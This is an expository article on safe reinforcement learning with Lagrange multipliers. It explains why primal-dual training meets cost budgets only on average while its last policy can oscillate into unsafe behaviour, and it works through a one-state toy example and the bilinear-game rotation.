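# Average-Iterate and Last-Iterate Constraint Satisfaction in Lagrangian Safe Reinforcement Learning

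## Constrained reinforcement learning and the Lagrange multiplier

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, called the cost, and caps how much of it the agent may accumulate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the example of wear on a robot's components, which a designer may be unable to limit by forbidding particular movements in advance. A common way to train under such a cap is to multiply the cost by an adjustable weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the result from the reward. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the cap and falls while the agent stays under it.

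Training produces one policy per update, and the developer normally deploys the last. The classical guarantees for this method instead apply to a policy that picks one of the stored training policies at random, while the final policy oscillates, as *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out. If half of the training policies are too dangerous and half are too cautious, a run can meet its safety constraint on average and still end on a dangerous policy. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) reports such swings in a simulated walker that had to keep its height under a limit. Within a single training run, the agent alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. Constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback (constrained RLHF) uses the same method to train language models to be helpful while keeping a learned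 measure of harm under a threshold.

### Rewards, costs and a budget

A policy, π, assigns a probability π(a|s) to every action a in every state s. Its expected return is the reward it collects on average over many episodes, where a reward that arrives t steps into the episode counts only γ^t times its face value, for some discount factor γ below 1:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

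The expected cost J_C(π) has the same form, with a cost c(s,a) in place of the reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of finding the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a budget d:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. There may be several costs, each with its own budget. Many papers, including *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), instead require a utility to stay above a threshold, which is equivalent after a change of sign.

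The budget limits only the expected cost. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes a CMDP's cap on average cost from the stricter requirement that a system never enter an unsafe state. That requirement calls for other tools, such as a runtime filter that blocks an action before it takes effect.

A very small CMDP can show most of the difficulties. It has one state, and every episode lasts a single step, so discounting doesn't matter. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.3. A policy is a single number p, the probability of taking the risky action. Its expected reward and expected cost are both p, so the constraint is p ≤ 0.3 and the best policy is p = 0.3. Lu and colleagues test their method on a one-state problem with two actions, and so does Szepesvári (2020) in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*.

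### Why the best policy is random

The optimal policy in the example chooses randomly between the safe and risky actions, with unequal probabilities. Neither deterministic policy is optimal, because "always safe" yields no reward and "always risky" has a cost more than three times the budget. In an ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, there is always a single deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

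A constraint can destroy both properties, as Szepesvári shows with an example that has two states, left and right. Moving from left to right earns +1 on the objective but −1 on the constrained quantity, which must average at least zero. Staying on the left earns nothing on either, and being on the right earns +1 on both. Only the immediate step counts. Episodes that begin on the right raise the constrained average, which allows the agent to move right in some of the episodes that begin on the left. The best policy on the left therefore depends on how often episodes begin on the right. If 80% of episodes begin on the left, the best policy stays there with probability 0.75; if 60% do, it stays with probability one third.

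An optimal policy needs only a limited amount of randomness, however. Ross showed in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) that with K constraints on long-run averages, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most K states. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that a feasible discounted problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. The toy example, with one constraint and one extra action, reaches this limit.

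Some engineers would rather not deploy a randomised policy. Szepesvári concedes that randomisation is hard to defend where people ask for accountability or an explanation, as with autonomous cars. But requiring a deterministic policy forfeits the whole reward of 0.3 in the example. In general, even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for large problems.

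### Occupancy measures

With more than one state, reward and cost become awkward functions of the policy, because a change of action in one state alters which states the agent reaches later. The standard remedy is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\nu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

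The factor (1−γ) makes the frequencies add up to 1. Expected return, scaled by this factor, is then a weighted sum, $(1-\gamma)J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\nu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and so is expected cost. Both are linear in ν. In the toy example, the occupancy measure is the pair (p, 1−p).

With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope. The only conditions are that no frequency is negative and that visits to each state balance starts and arrivals there. A CMDP is therefore a linear program in ν, and dividing ν(s,a) by the total frequency of state s recovers the policy π(a|s). The problem need not be convex in the policy's parameters, which are what training adjusts. Ding and colleagues construct a CMDP in which the return is not concave in these parameters and the set of parameters that satisfy the constraint is not convex.

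### The Lagrangian, its saddle point and strong duality

The Lagrangian replaces the hard budget with a price λ ≥ 0 on every unit of cost above it, and gives credit at the same rate for every unit below:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

In the example this is p − λ(p − 0.3), or (1−λ)p + 0.3λ. The policy side tries to make L large and the multiplier side tries to make it small. A saddle point is a pair (π*, λ*) from which neither side can improve by changing alone:

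$$L(\pi,\lambda^*)\;\le\;L(\pi^*,\lambda^*)\;\le\;L(\pi^*,\lambda)\qquad\text{for all }\pi\text{ and all }\lambda\ge 0.$$

For the toy problem, the pair is p = 0.3 and λ = 1. When λ = 1, the Lagrangian equals 0.3 for every p, and when p = 0.3, it equals 0.3 for every λ. If λ were below 1, p = 1 would maximize the Lagrangian, and if λ were above 1, p = 0 would.

For each price one can ask how large the Lagrangian gets when the policy is free to ignore the budget. The answer, D(λ) = max over π of L(π,λ), is the dual function, and it is never below the true constrained optimum, because a policy within budget loses nothing through the price term. Here D(λ) is 1 − 0.7λ up to λ = 1 and 0.3λ beyond, a V whose lowest point is 0.3, at λ = 1. That is exactly the best reward the constraint allows. Strong duality is the name for this coincidence:

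$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\pi\,L(\pi,\lambda)\;=\;\max_{\pi:\,J_C(\pi)\le d}J_R(\pi).$$

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that strong duality holds for CMDPs in general, provided that rewards are bounded and the Slater condition holds. They consider the best achievable return as a function of the budget. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, any weighted average of the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets is itself the occupancy measure of a single policy. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy's return and cost are the same weighted averages of the two policies' returns and costs. The function is therefore concave, and strong duality follows by a standard theorem. The slope of the function is the optimal multiplier. In the example, raising the budget from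 0.30 to 0.31 would increase the reward by 0.01, so the multiplier is 1.

The Slater condition requires some policy $\bar\pi$ that satisfies the constraint with room to spare:

$$J_C(\bar\pi)\le d-\xi\quad\text{for some }\xi>0.$$

The slack ξ is called the Slater gap, and the "always safe" policy gives a gap of 0.3 in the example. A positive gap keeps the optimal multiplier λ* bounded, since Ding and colleagues show that λ* is at most the difference in return between the best policy and the Slater policy, divided by ξ. In the toy problem this bound is (0.3 − 0)/0.3 = 1, which is tight. With a budget of zero, the gap would be zero and every multiplier from 1 upwards would be optimal.

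Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting error is small if the network is flexible enough. A network that can match any policy to within ε in every state can reproduce that policy's occupancy measure to within ε/(1−γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. This result covers what a network can represent and does not show that gradient training will find it.

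Training an ordinary agent on the combined reward r − λ*c is not guaranteed to solve the constrained problem, even when λ* is known. Moskovitz and colleagues call the belief that it will the "scalarization fallacy". In the example, both actions have a combined reward of zero at λ = 1, so p = 0.3 scores no better than p = 0 or p = 1. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, but only the uniform strategy cannot be exploited.

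*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), published two years after the duality theorem by the same four authors, shows that strong duality can give the optimal value and multipliers but leave the policy undetermined. In its example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and should otherwise be at the base. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards singles that policy out, even though the duality gap is zero.

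### One round of a primal-dual method

In practice nobody knows λ* beforehand, and a primal-dual method learns it alongside the policy. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier. With policy parameters θ and step sizes η₁ and η₂, the basic update is

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta_1\nabla_\theta L(\pi_{\theta_k},\lambda_k),\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+\eta_2\,(J_C(\pi_{\theta_k})-d)\big]_+ .$$

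The policy takes an ascent step on the Lagrangian, and the multiplier changes in proportion to the violation. The bracket [·]₊ is a projection that replaces a negative result with zero, since a negative multiplier would reward the policy for incurring cost. In many analyses, the projection also caps the multiplier at an upper bound derived from the Slater gap.

A natural starting point for the toy problem is p = 0.5 and λ = 0. Both step sizes are 0.1, and the policy parameter is p itself, kept between 0 and 1.

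- The slope of the Lagrangian in p is 1 − λ = 1, so p moves from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6.
- The violation is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so λ moves from 0 to 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

The policy was already over budget and has gone further over because λ is still far below 1. A second round takes p to 0.698 and λ to 0.05. Some versions update p first and then use the new value of 0.6 to update λ, so the first round ends at λ = 0.03. In a real task, the program has no formula for the slope or the violation and estimates both from sampled episodes.

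Practitioners like the approach because, as Bista notes, it turns standard algorithms such as PPO and SAC into constrained ones with relatively small code changes. It also scales to large neural networks. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) attribute the approach's popularity to its computational efficiency and the freedom to choose how the policy is represented.

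### Which policy comes out

After T rounds, the method has produced T policies, π₀ to π_{T−1}, and T multipliers. Each policy, or each pair of policy and multiplier, is called an iterate. The "output" of the run can mean several things.

The average iterate is the time-average of all of them, which for policies means the average of their occupancy measures:

$$\bar\nu_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\nu_{\pi_k}.$$

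To act on that average, the mixture policy draws one of the T stored policies uniformly at random before each episode and runs it until the episode ends. The last iterate is π_{T−1}, the single policy obtained at the end of training.

Suppose a run on the toy problem produced two policies, first p = 0 and then p = 0.6. The average iterate is p = 0.3, the exact optimum, but the last iterate is p = 0.6, twice the budget. The mixture policy picks one of the two policies with equal probability, so it runs either a policy that never takes the risky action or one that takes it 60% of the time. This averaging across policies differs from the averaging inside the CMDP, where a single policy with p = 0.3 spreads its risk over its own episodes. The weak violation, which lets the first policy's unused budget offset the second's excess, is zero for this run, while the strong violation, which adds up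 only the excesses, is 0.3.

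## What the guarantees for averaged policies prove

The standard proof that the average iterate is close to optimal treats training as a game between the policy and the multiplier, as in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020).

### From low regret to a saddle point

A player's regret is the gap between its actual total over T rounds and the total that the best single fixed choice would have earned against the same opponent. With Λ as the cap on the multiplier, the two regrets are

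$$\mathrm{Reg}_\pi=\max_\pi\sum_{k}L(\pi,\lambda_k)-\sum_k L(\pi_k,\lambda_k),\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_\lambda=\sum_k L(\pi_k,\lambda_k)-\min_{0\le\lambda\le\Lambda}\sum_k L(\pi_k,\lambda).$$

Regret is low if it grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round shrinks to zero.

For the multiplier this takes one line of algebra. Write g_k = J_C(π_k) − d for the violation in round k. Projection never moves the multiplier further from a permitted value λ, so the update rule gives

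$$(\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda)^2\le(\lambda_k-\lambda)^2+2\eta_2\,g_k(\lambda_k-\lambda)+\eta_2^2\,g_k^2 .$$

When we sum over all rounds, the squared distances cancel except for the first and the last, which leaves the bound Reg_λ ≤ Λ²/(2η₂) + η₂TG²/2, where G is the largest possible size of a violation. A step size proportional to 1/√T makes both terms grow like √T. In the toy problem, with Λ = 2 and G = 0.7, the best such step size gives a regret of at most 1.4√T, or 0.014 per round after 10,000 rounds. The policy's regret has a similar bound, but the proof is harder because changing the action in one state affects which states come next.

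Adding the two regrets removes the sum they share. The Lagrangian is also linear in the multiplier and linear in the occupancy measure, apart from constants, so an average of Lagrangians equals the Lagrangian of an average. Let λ̄ be the average multiplier and π̄ the policy whose occupancy measure is the average iterate. Then

$$\max_\pi L(\pi,\bar\lambda)-\min_{0\le\lambda\le\Lambda}L(\bar\pi,\lambda)=\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_\pi+\mathrm{Reg}_\lambda}{T}=:\varepsilon .$$

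The left side measures how much the two players could gain in total by deviating from the averaged pair. It is zero at a saddle point, so a small ε means the averaged pair is nearly a saddle point.

To get from there to a statement about reward, put the optimal policy π* into the first term. It stays within budget, so L(π*,λ̄) is at least J_R(π*). Putting λ = 0 into the second term leaves J_R(π̄). The averaged policy therefore falls short of the optimal reward by at most ε. For safety, put λ = Λ into the second term instead. If π̄ exceeds the budget by v, then

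$$J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\bar\pi)+\Lambda v\le\varepsilon .$$

A policy that exceeds the budget by v may earn more reward than π*, but at most λ*v more, because λ* is the rate at which the optimal reward rises with the budget. So (Λ − λ*)v ≤ ε, and if the cap Λ is at least 2λ*, then v ≤ 2ε/Λ. The Slater gap can be used to choose such a cap.

Low regret alone cannot guarantee anything about the individual policies. Suppose the multiplier in the toy problem stays at 1 while the policy alternates for ever between p = 0.6 and p = 0. At λ = 1 every policy has a Lagrangian of 0.3, so the policy player has no regret. The violations of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel, so after any even number of rounds the multiplier player has none either. Both regrets are exactly zero, the average is exactly optimal, and the policy never settles. (A real primal-dual run moves the multiplier too, and the pair circles the saddle point.)

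### The rate for natural policy gradient

Ding and colleagues supply the missing bound on the policy side for a method they call natural policy gradient primal-dual (NPG-PD), which they first published in 2020 and extended in the later journal version. A natural gradient step rescales the ordinary gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. When the policy is a table with a softmax over actions in each state, the step has a simple form:

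$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}A_k(s,a)\Big).$$

A_k(s,a) is the advantage, meaning how much better action a does in state s than the policy's own average there, with reward and cost combined at the current price. Each step improves the combined objective at that price. Reward or safety taken separately may get worse, which is why the proof follows their averages over the run. With rewards and costs between 0 and 1 and exact gradients, the result is

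$$\frac1T\sum_{k}\big(J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\pi_k)\big)\le\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T},\qquad \Big[\frac1T\sum_{k}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\Big]_+\le\frac{2/\xi+4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}.$$

Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. For the ordinary gradient, Ding and colleagues could prove only a rate of 1/T^{1/4}, and its constants grow with both numbers. When the program estimates gradients from sampled episodes, reaching an average error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes, down from 1/ε⁶ in the 2020 version. For policies that cannot represent every behaviour, the 1/√T rate still holds, but with an added error that more training does not remove.

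The constants are less encouraging than the rate. In the toy problem, with γ = 0 and ξ = 0.3, the theorem ensures that the average cost over 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.38, against a budget of 0.3. At γ = 0.99, the bound on the reward gap is 70,000/√T. Since no return can exceed 100, this bound is uninformative until round 490,000. Practical runs may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that any particular run will.

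### Weak and strong violation

In the second bound, the bracket [·]₊ stands outside the average, so the theorem limits only weak violation. Strong violation has the bracket inside the sum:

$$\text{weak}=\sum_{k}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big),\qquad \text{strong}=\sum_{k}\big[J_C(\pi_k)-d\big]_+ .$$

A bound on strong violation implies the same bound on weak violation, but not the reverse. If a run alternates between p = 0.6 and p = 0, its weak violation returns to zero after every second episode, while its strong violation reaches 150 after 1,000 episodes, an average of 0.15 per episode.

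Reward can be measured in the same two ways. The unsafe policy earns 0.6, more than any safe policy can, and the surplus makes up for the episodes in which the agent earned nothing. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) observe that most of the literature defines violation in the averaged sense, and they consider such algorithms unsuitable for safety-critical use.

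Efroni and colleagues focused on the difference between strong and weak violation. They studied an agent that learns an unknown CMDP with finitely many states while acting in it for K episodes, and they proved bounds for four algorithms. Two of the algorithms plan each episode by solving a linear program over occupancy measures, and their strong violation grows no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors. The other two adjust a Lagrange multiplier, and the paper bounds only their weak violation, again at order √K, because Efroni and colleagues could not bound their strong violation.

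A bound on strong violation, unlike one on weak violation, limits how many episodes can exceed the budget by a given amount. If strong violation over K episodes is at most C√K, then at most 10C√K episodes can exceed the budget by 0.1 or more, and their share of all episodes shrinks to zero as K grows.

However, the linear programs require a lot of computation. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the smaller of the two has on the order of SAH variables, and the agent solves a new one each episode. Efroni and colleagues considered multiplier methods worth analysing, despite the weaker result, because they avoid solving these programs.

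They left open whether a Lagrangian method could achieve the stronger guarantee. They suspected that the gap was real, not a weakness of their proof, because it came directly from the bounds that convex analysis provides for such methods. Müller and colleagues agree, and attribute the cancellations to oscillation in the method itself. In 2024 they gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with a strong guarantee, but they had to change the updates to get it.

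### Ways to run an averaged policy

The theorem guarantees a good average, so a developer who wants to rely on it has to run that average. The most direct way is to run the mixture policy, which draws each of the run's K policies with probability 1/K. The expected return of the draw is then the average return of the run, and its shortfall is the regret divided by K, as Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

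One drawback is storage: ten thousand copies of a network with a million 32-bit parameters take up 40 gigabytes, and with a billion parameters they take up 40 terabytes. A more serious drawback for safety is that the constraint holds only in expectation over the draw, so the policy drawn may violate it badly, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*.

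How much this matters depends on episode length. In the one-step toy problem, choosing p = 0.6 or p = 0 with equal probability at the start of each episode is indistinguishable from running p = 0.3, since both take the risky action 30% of the time. With 100 such decisions per episode and a budget of 30 risky actions, the policy p = 0.3 takes about 30 and exceeds 45 in fewer than one episode in a thousand. The mixture takes either none or about 60, so it exceeds 45 in about half of all episodes. If a developer draws once and keeps that policy for the whole deployment, there is a 50% chance that it will average about 60 risky actions per episode, twice the budget.

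Testing the stored policies and keeping the best one does not solve the problem either. At least one of them must violate the constraint no more than the average does, but that policy may earn very little reward, as in the alternating run, where the only safe policy earns none.

#### Averaging occupancy measures

The single policy π̄ from the proof reproduces the average exactly. Computing it requires the occupancy measure of every stored policy, which requires a model of the environment or enough data to estimate those measures. The algorithm of Bai and colleagues outputs an averaged occupancy measure and the policy derived from it. The algorithm stores one number per state-action pair and assumes a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any given state and action.

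Averaging the action probabilities state by state is much easier, but it gives a different policy. Consider an agent that first decides whether to enter a room and then, if inside, whether to take a risky action. One policy always enters and never takes the risk. Another never enters but would always take the risk if it did. Both have zero cost. Averaging their probabilities gives a policy that enters in half of its episodes and takes the risk in half of those, so a quarter of its episodes are unsafe. Averaging the occupancy measures avoids this error because only the first policy spends time in the room.

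#### Averaging network weights

Averaging the weights of the stored networks needs no model and leaves only one network to store. But as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note, the guarantee covers an average of policies, not an average of their parameters. The two can differ even when there is only one parameter. Suppose the probability p of the risky action is a logistic function of a single weight, and two stored policies have p = 0.99 and p = 0.4. The mean of these probabilities is 0.695, just inside a budget of 0.7, but averaging the weights gives p = 0.89. With p = 0.6 and p = 0.01, averaging the weights gives 0.11, which is below the mean of 0.305. In a deep network, nobody can tell in advance which direction the error will take. The non-convex example of Ding and colleagues rules out a general guarantee for averaged parameters, since two sets of parameters that both satisfy a constraint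 can have an average that violates it.

#### Letting the multiplier run after training

State augmentation lets the agent's behaviour change with the multiplier, rather than seeking one fixed policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multiplier λ to what the policy observes, and train a single policy π(a|s,λ) to maximise the Lagrangian for every value of λ in a range. The multiplier follows its update rule only in deployment, where it rises after the agent exceeds the constraint limit and falls after the agent stays below it.

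In the toy problem, the trained policy takes the risky action when λ is below 1 and the safe action when it is above 1. With a step size of 0.1, each risky action raises λ by 0.07 and each safe action lowers it by 0.03. These changes cancel out when 30% of actions are risky, which is the optimal frequency. The agent reaches this frequency by switching between two policies, neither of which is optimal, as λ tracks its cumulative constraint violation.

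Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average along a single trajectory satisfies every constraint with probability one, which is stronger than a guarantee in expectation over a random draw. The expected reward comes within η_λB²/2 of the optimum, where η_λ is the multiplier's step size and B bounds the violation in any one step. For the toy problem, this bound is about 0.025. The proof assumes the Slater condition, bounded rewards, and unbiased measurements of how well the current policy meets each constraint.

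A simulated agent trained with the method had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, the policy met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. In the smaller base-and-two-regions problem, the augmented policy switched behaviour in the same rollout in which the multiplier crossed its threshold. An ordinary primal-dual method left running took roughly 8,000 more rollouts to switch, because it had to relearn the appropriate policy each time, and it accumulated larger temporary violations.

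The guarantee still applies to an average, now taken over the life of the deployed system. If λ starts at zero in the toy problem, the agent takes 15 risky actions in a row before its first safe one. The deployed system must also measure its own costs, because the multiplier is updated from them.

Later variants change what happens when the budget runs out. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts two designs that both track the accumulated constraint in the state. One, by Sootla and colleagues (2022), assigns a reward of minus infinity as soon as the safety budget goes negative, and so aims to satisfy the constraint in almost every trajectory. The 2026 method uses a bounded penalty, which allows bounds on regret and violation but lets the policy temporarily exceed the budget.

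### When an average is good enough

For some constraints, only the average matters. Lu and colleagues give the example of a wireless network controller that maximises the data rate delivered to users within a total energy budget. Energy saved on Monday can be used on Tuesday without loss, so a controller that alternates between high-energy and low-energy policies meets the budget as well as a steady one does. Bai and colleagues mention a similar constraint, the limit on average power in sensor networks.

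Müller and colleagues argue that driving with excessive care in one episode does not compensate for hitting a wall in the previous one. Savings in one episode can offset costs in another only if a unit of cost does the same damage whenever it occurs and a unit saved elsewhere can repair that damage. The first condition can fail even without a catastrophe. If the damage in an episode of 100 decisions grows with the square of the number of risky actions, the mixture of p = 0.6 and p = 0 does about twice as much damage as the steady policy p = 0.3, although both have the same expected cost.

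### Zero violation by tightening the budget

The bounds so far allow the average policy to exceed the budget slightly, by an amount that shrinks with training. Training against a stricter budget d − κ removes this excess if the margin κ is at least as large as the remaining error. Ding and colleagues show that after on the order of 1/ε² rounds, a margin proportional to ε brings the average violation to exactly zero while the average reward stays within order ε of the optimum.

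The margin reduces reward only slightly because the best achievable reward changes gradually with the budget. Bai and colleagues bound the lost reward by κ/ξ, with returns scaled to at most 1. For κ = 0.05 in the toy problem, the bound is 0.17 and the actual loss is 0.05. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier method with zero violation needed on the order of 1/ε⁵, although it did not need a generative model. In their simulated queue, the average constraint value over 100 runs settled slightly outside the limit without a margin and within it with one, at nearly the same reward.

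The same device works in several settings. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) introduced it for ordinary CMDPs. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy* (2022) extended it to general parameterised policies. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) extended it to objectives that are concave in the occupancy measure.

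However, a guarantee of "zero violation" can still allow unsafe policies. The theorem of Bai and colleagues holds in expectation over the random samples drawn in training, so an individual run can still end with an unsafe policy. Ding and colleagues prove zero weak violation, which individual policies can satisfy on average while some exceed the budget. If the toy budget is tightened from 0.3 to 0.25, for example, a run that alternates between p = 0.5 and p = 0 meets the stricter limit on average, but every second policy exceeds the original budget by 0.2. To protect against swings between zero and twice the target, the developer would have to lower the target to 0.15, which gives up half of the achievable reward.

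## Why the policy and the multiplier circle the solution

Real primal-dual runs also oscillate, though more smoothly than the invented run that jumps between p = 0.6 and p = 0. The oscillation arises because the Lagrangian is linear in each of the occupancy measure and the multiplier, so it has no curvature in either variable to damp the motion. This can occur even with a single state, noise-free data and no neural network.

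### The bilinear game

The simplest game of this kind gives each player one number. One player picks x to make the product xy small, and the other picks y to make it large:

$$\min_x\max_y\; xy .$$

The only saddle point is (0, 0). The toy problem is the same game with the origin moved. Substituting x = p − 0.3 and y = λ − 1 turns its Lagrangian into 0.3 − xy, where x is the constraint violation and y is how much the multiplier exceeds its optimal value.

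Suppose both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, each using the other's old value:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta y_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+\eta x_k .$$

When we square both equations and add them, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$x_{k+1}^2+y_{k+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_k^2+y_k^2).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance to the solution by √(1+η²). At η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step and 1.64-fold in 100 steps. Moskovitz and colleagues use this calculation, which they credit to Daskalakis and colleagues, to prove that ordinary gradient steps can fail to reach a saddle point. The distance grows because the combined step is always at right angles to the line joining the current point to the solution, so it follows a tangent to a circle around the solution and ends outside that circle.

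The eigenvalues of the update separate the turning from the growth. In matrix form,

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{k+1}\\ y_{k+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\eta\\ \eta&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_k\\ y_k\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{with eigenvalues } 1\pm i\eta .$$

The imaginary part of the eigenvalues makes the pair rotate, and their modulus, √(1+η²), is the factor by which the pair's distance from the solution grows at each step. A linear update converges from every starting point only if all its eigenvalues have modulus below 1. At η = 0.1 the pair turns by 5.7 degrees per step, so a full turn takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further out. At η = 0.01 a full turn takes about 628 steps and ends 3% further out. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral, but even one that decays to zero cannot bring the pair closer, because each step still multiplies the distance by more than 1.

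*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) extends the argument to many variables. In the game xᵀAy, each singular value σ of the matrix A contributes a pair of eigenvalues 1 ± iησ, so the iterates combine several rotations, each with its own speed.

### Alternating steps and the average

Many implementations update the policy first and then use the new policy to update the multiplier. Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, compare the equations for the eigenvalues z under the two schemes:

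$$\text{simultaneous: }(z-1)^2+\eta^2=0,\qquad \text{alternating: }(z-1)^2+\eta^2z=0 .$$

The alternating equation expands to z² − (2 − η²)z + 1 = 0. Its roots multiply to 1 and, for η below 2, are complex conjugates, so each has modulus 1. The pair (x, y) keeps moving around the ellipse on which x² + y² − ηxy equals its starting value, so it neither converges to the solution nor diverges from it. At η = 0.1, the ellipse is nearly a circle.

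*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) relates this behaviour to symplectic integrators, numerical schemes that preserve energy and volume. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that almost every such run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, yet the players' regret stays bounded however long the game lasts. Regret per round therefore falls like 1/T, faster than the 1/√T in the standard proof for averaged policies.

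Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, show that with alternating steps the average iterate approaches the solution at a rate of 1/t. With simultaneous steps, the average eventually diverges, as the last iterate does. At η = 0.1, it gets closer to the solution for the first couple of hundred steps, but after 1,000 steps it is about 1.4 times as far from the solution as the starting point, and the last iterate is 145 times as far.

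This outward spiral does not contradict the guarantees for averaged policies, because those guarantees assume that both players choose from bounded sets. In a CMDP, the policy's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the cap Λ limits the multiplier. These limits stop the policy and the multiplier from spiralling outward indefinitely, but do not make them converge to the solution.

### One cycle of safe training

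The run that starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 0, with simultaneous steps of 0.1, goes through four phases that show how the rotation affects safety.

1. The violation raises the multiplier. The policy is over budget, so λ climbs, but while λ is below 1 the risky action still pays. The policy reaches p = 1 in round 6 and stays there until λ passes 1 in round 17.
2. The policy turns cautious. Risk now costs more than it earns, and p falls. It remains above 0.3 until round 33, so λ keeps rising and peaks at 1.76.
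3. The multiplier falls too late. The policy reaches p = 0 in round 37, where it is perfectly safe and earns nothing. From there λ drops by only 0.03 per round and does not get below 1 until round 60.
4. The policy turns unsafe again. It crosses the budget in round 76, when λ has sunk to 0.68, far too low to hold it there. The overshoot takes p to 0.65 in round 92.

From about round 60, the run repeats a loop of roughly 65 rounds in which p moves between 0 and 0.65 and λ between 0.68 and 1.38. The policy is over budget in about half of these rounds, so a developer who stops at an arbitrary round has roughly an even chance of deploying an unsafe policy. At worst, the policy takes the risky action more than twice as often as the budget allows.

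The delay arises because the multiplier is a running total of past violations, scaled by the step size. It goes on rising as long as there is any violation at all, so it peaks when the violation has just disappeared, not when the violation is largest. The running total also explains why the average looks safe. Unless projection intervenes,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)=\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta_2},$$

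so whenever λ returns to an earlier value, the violations since then have cancelled exactly. The weak violation stays small because the multiplier goes round in a loop.

A different kind of policy step changes the shape of the loop but does not remove it. Lu and colleagues ran NPG-PD on a two-action problem with the same optimum, 30% risky and 70% safe, and its iterates oscillated too. With a softmax policy and very small steps, the run conserves the quantity

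$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)+\tfrac12(\lambda-\lambda^*)^2 ,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy can approach the optimum only when the multiplier moves away from its own, and the reverse.

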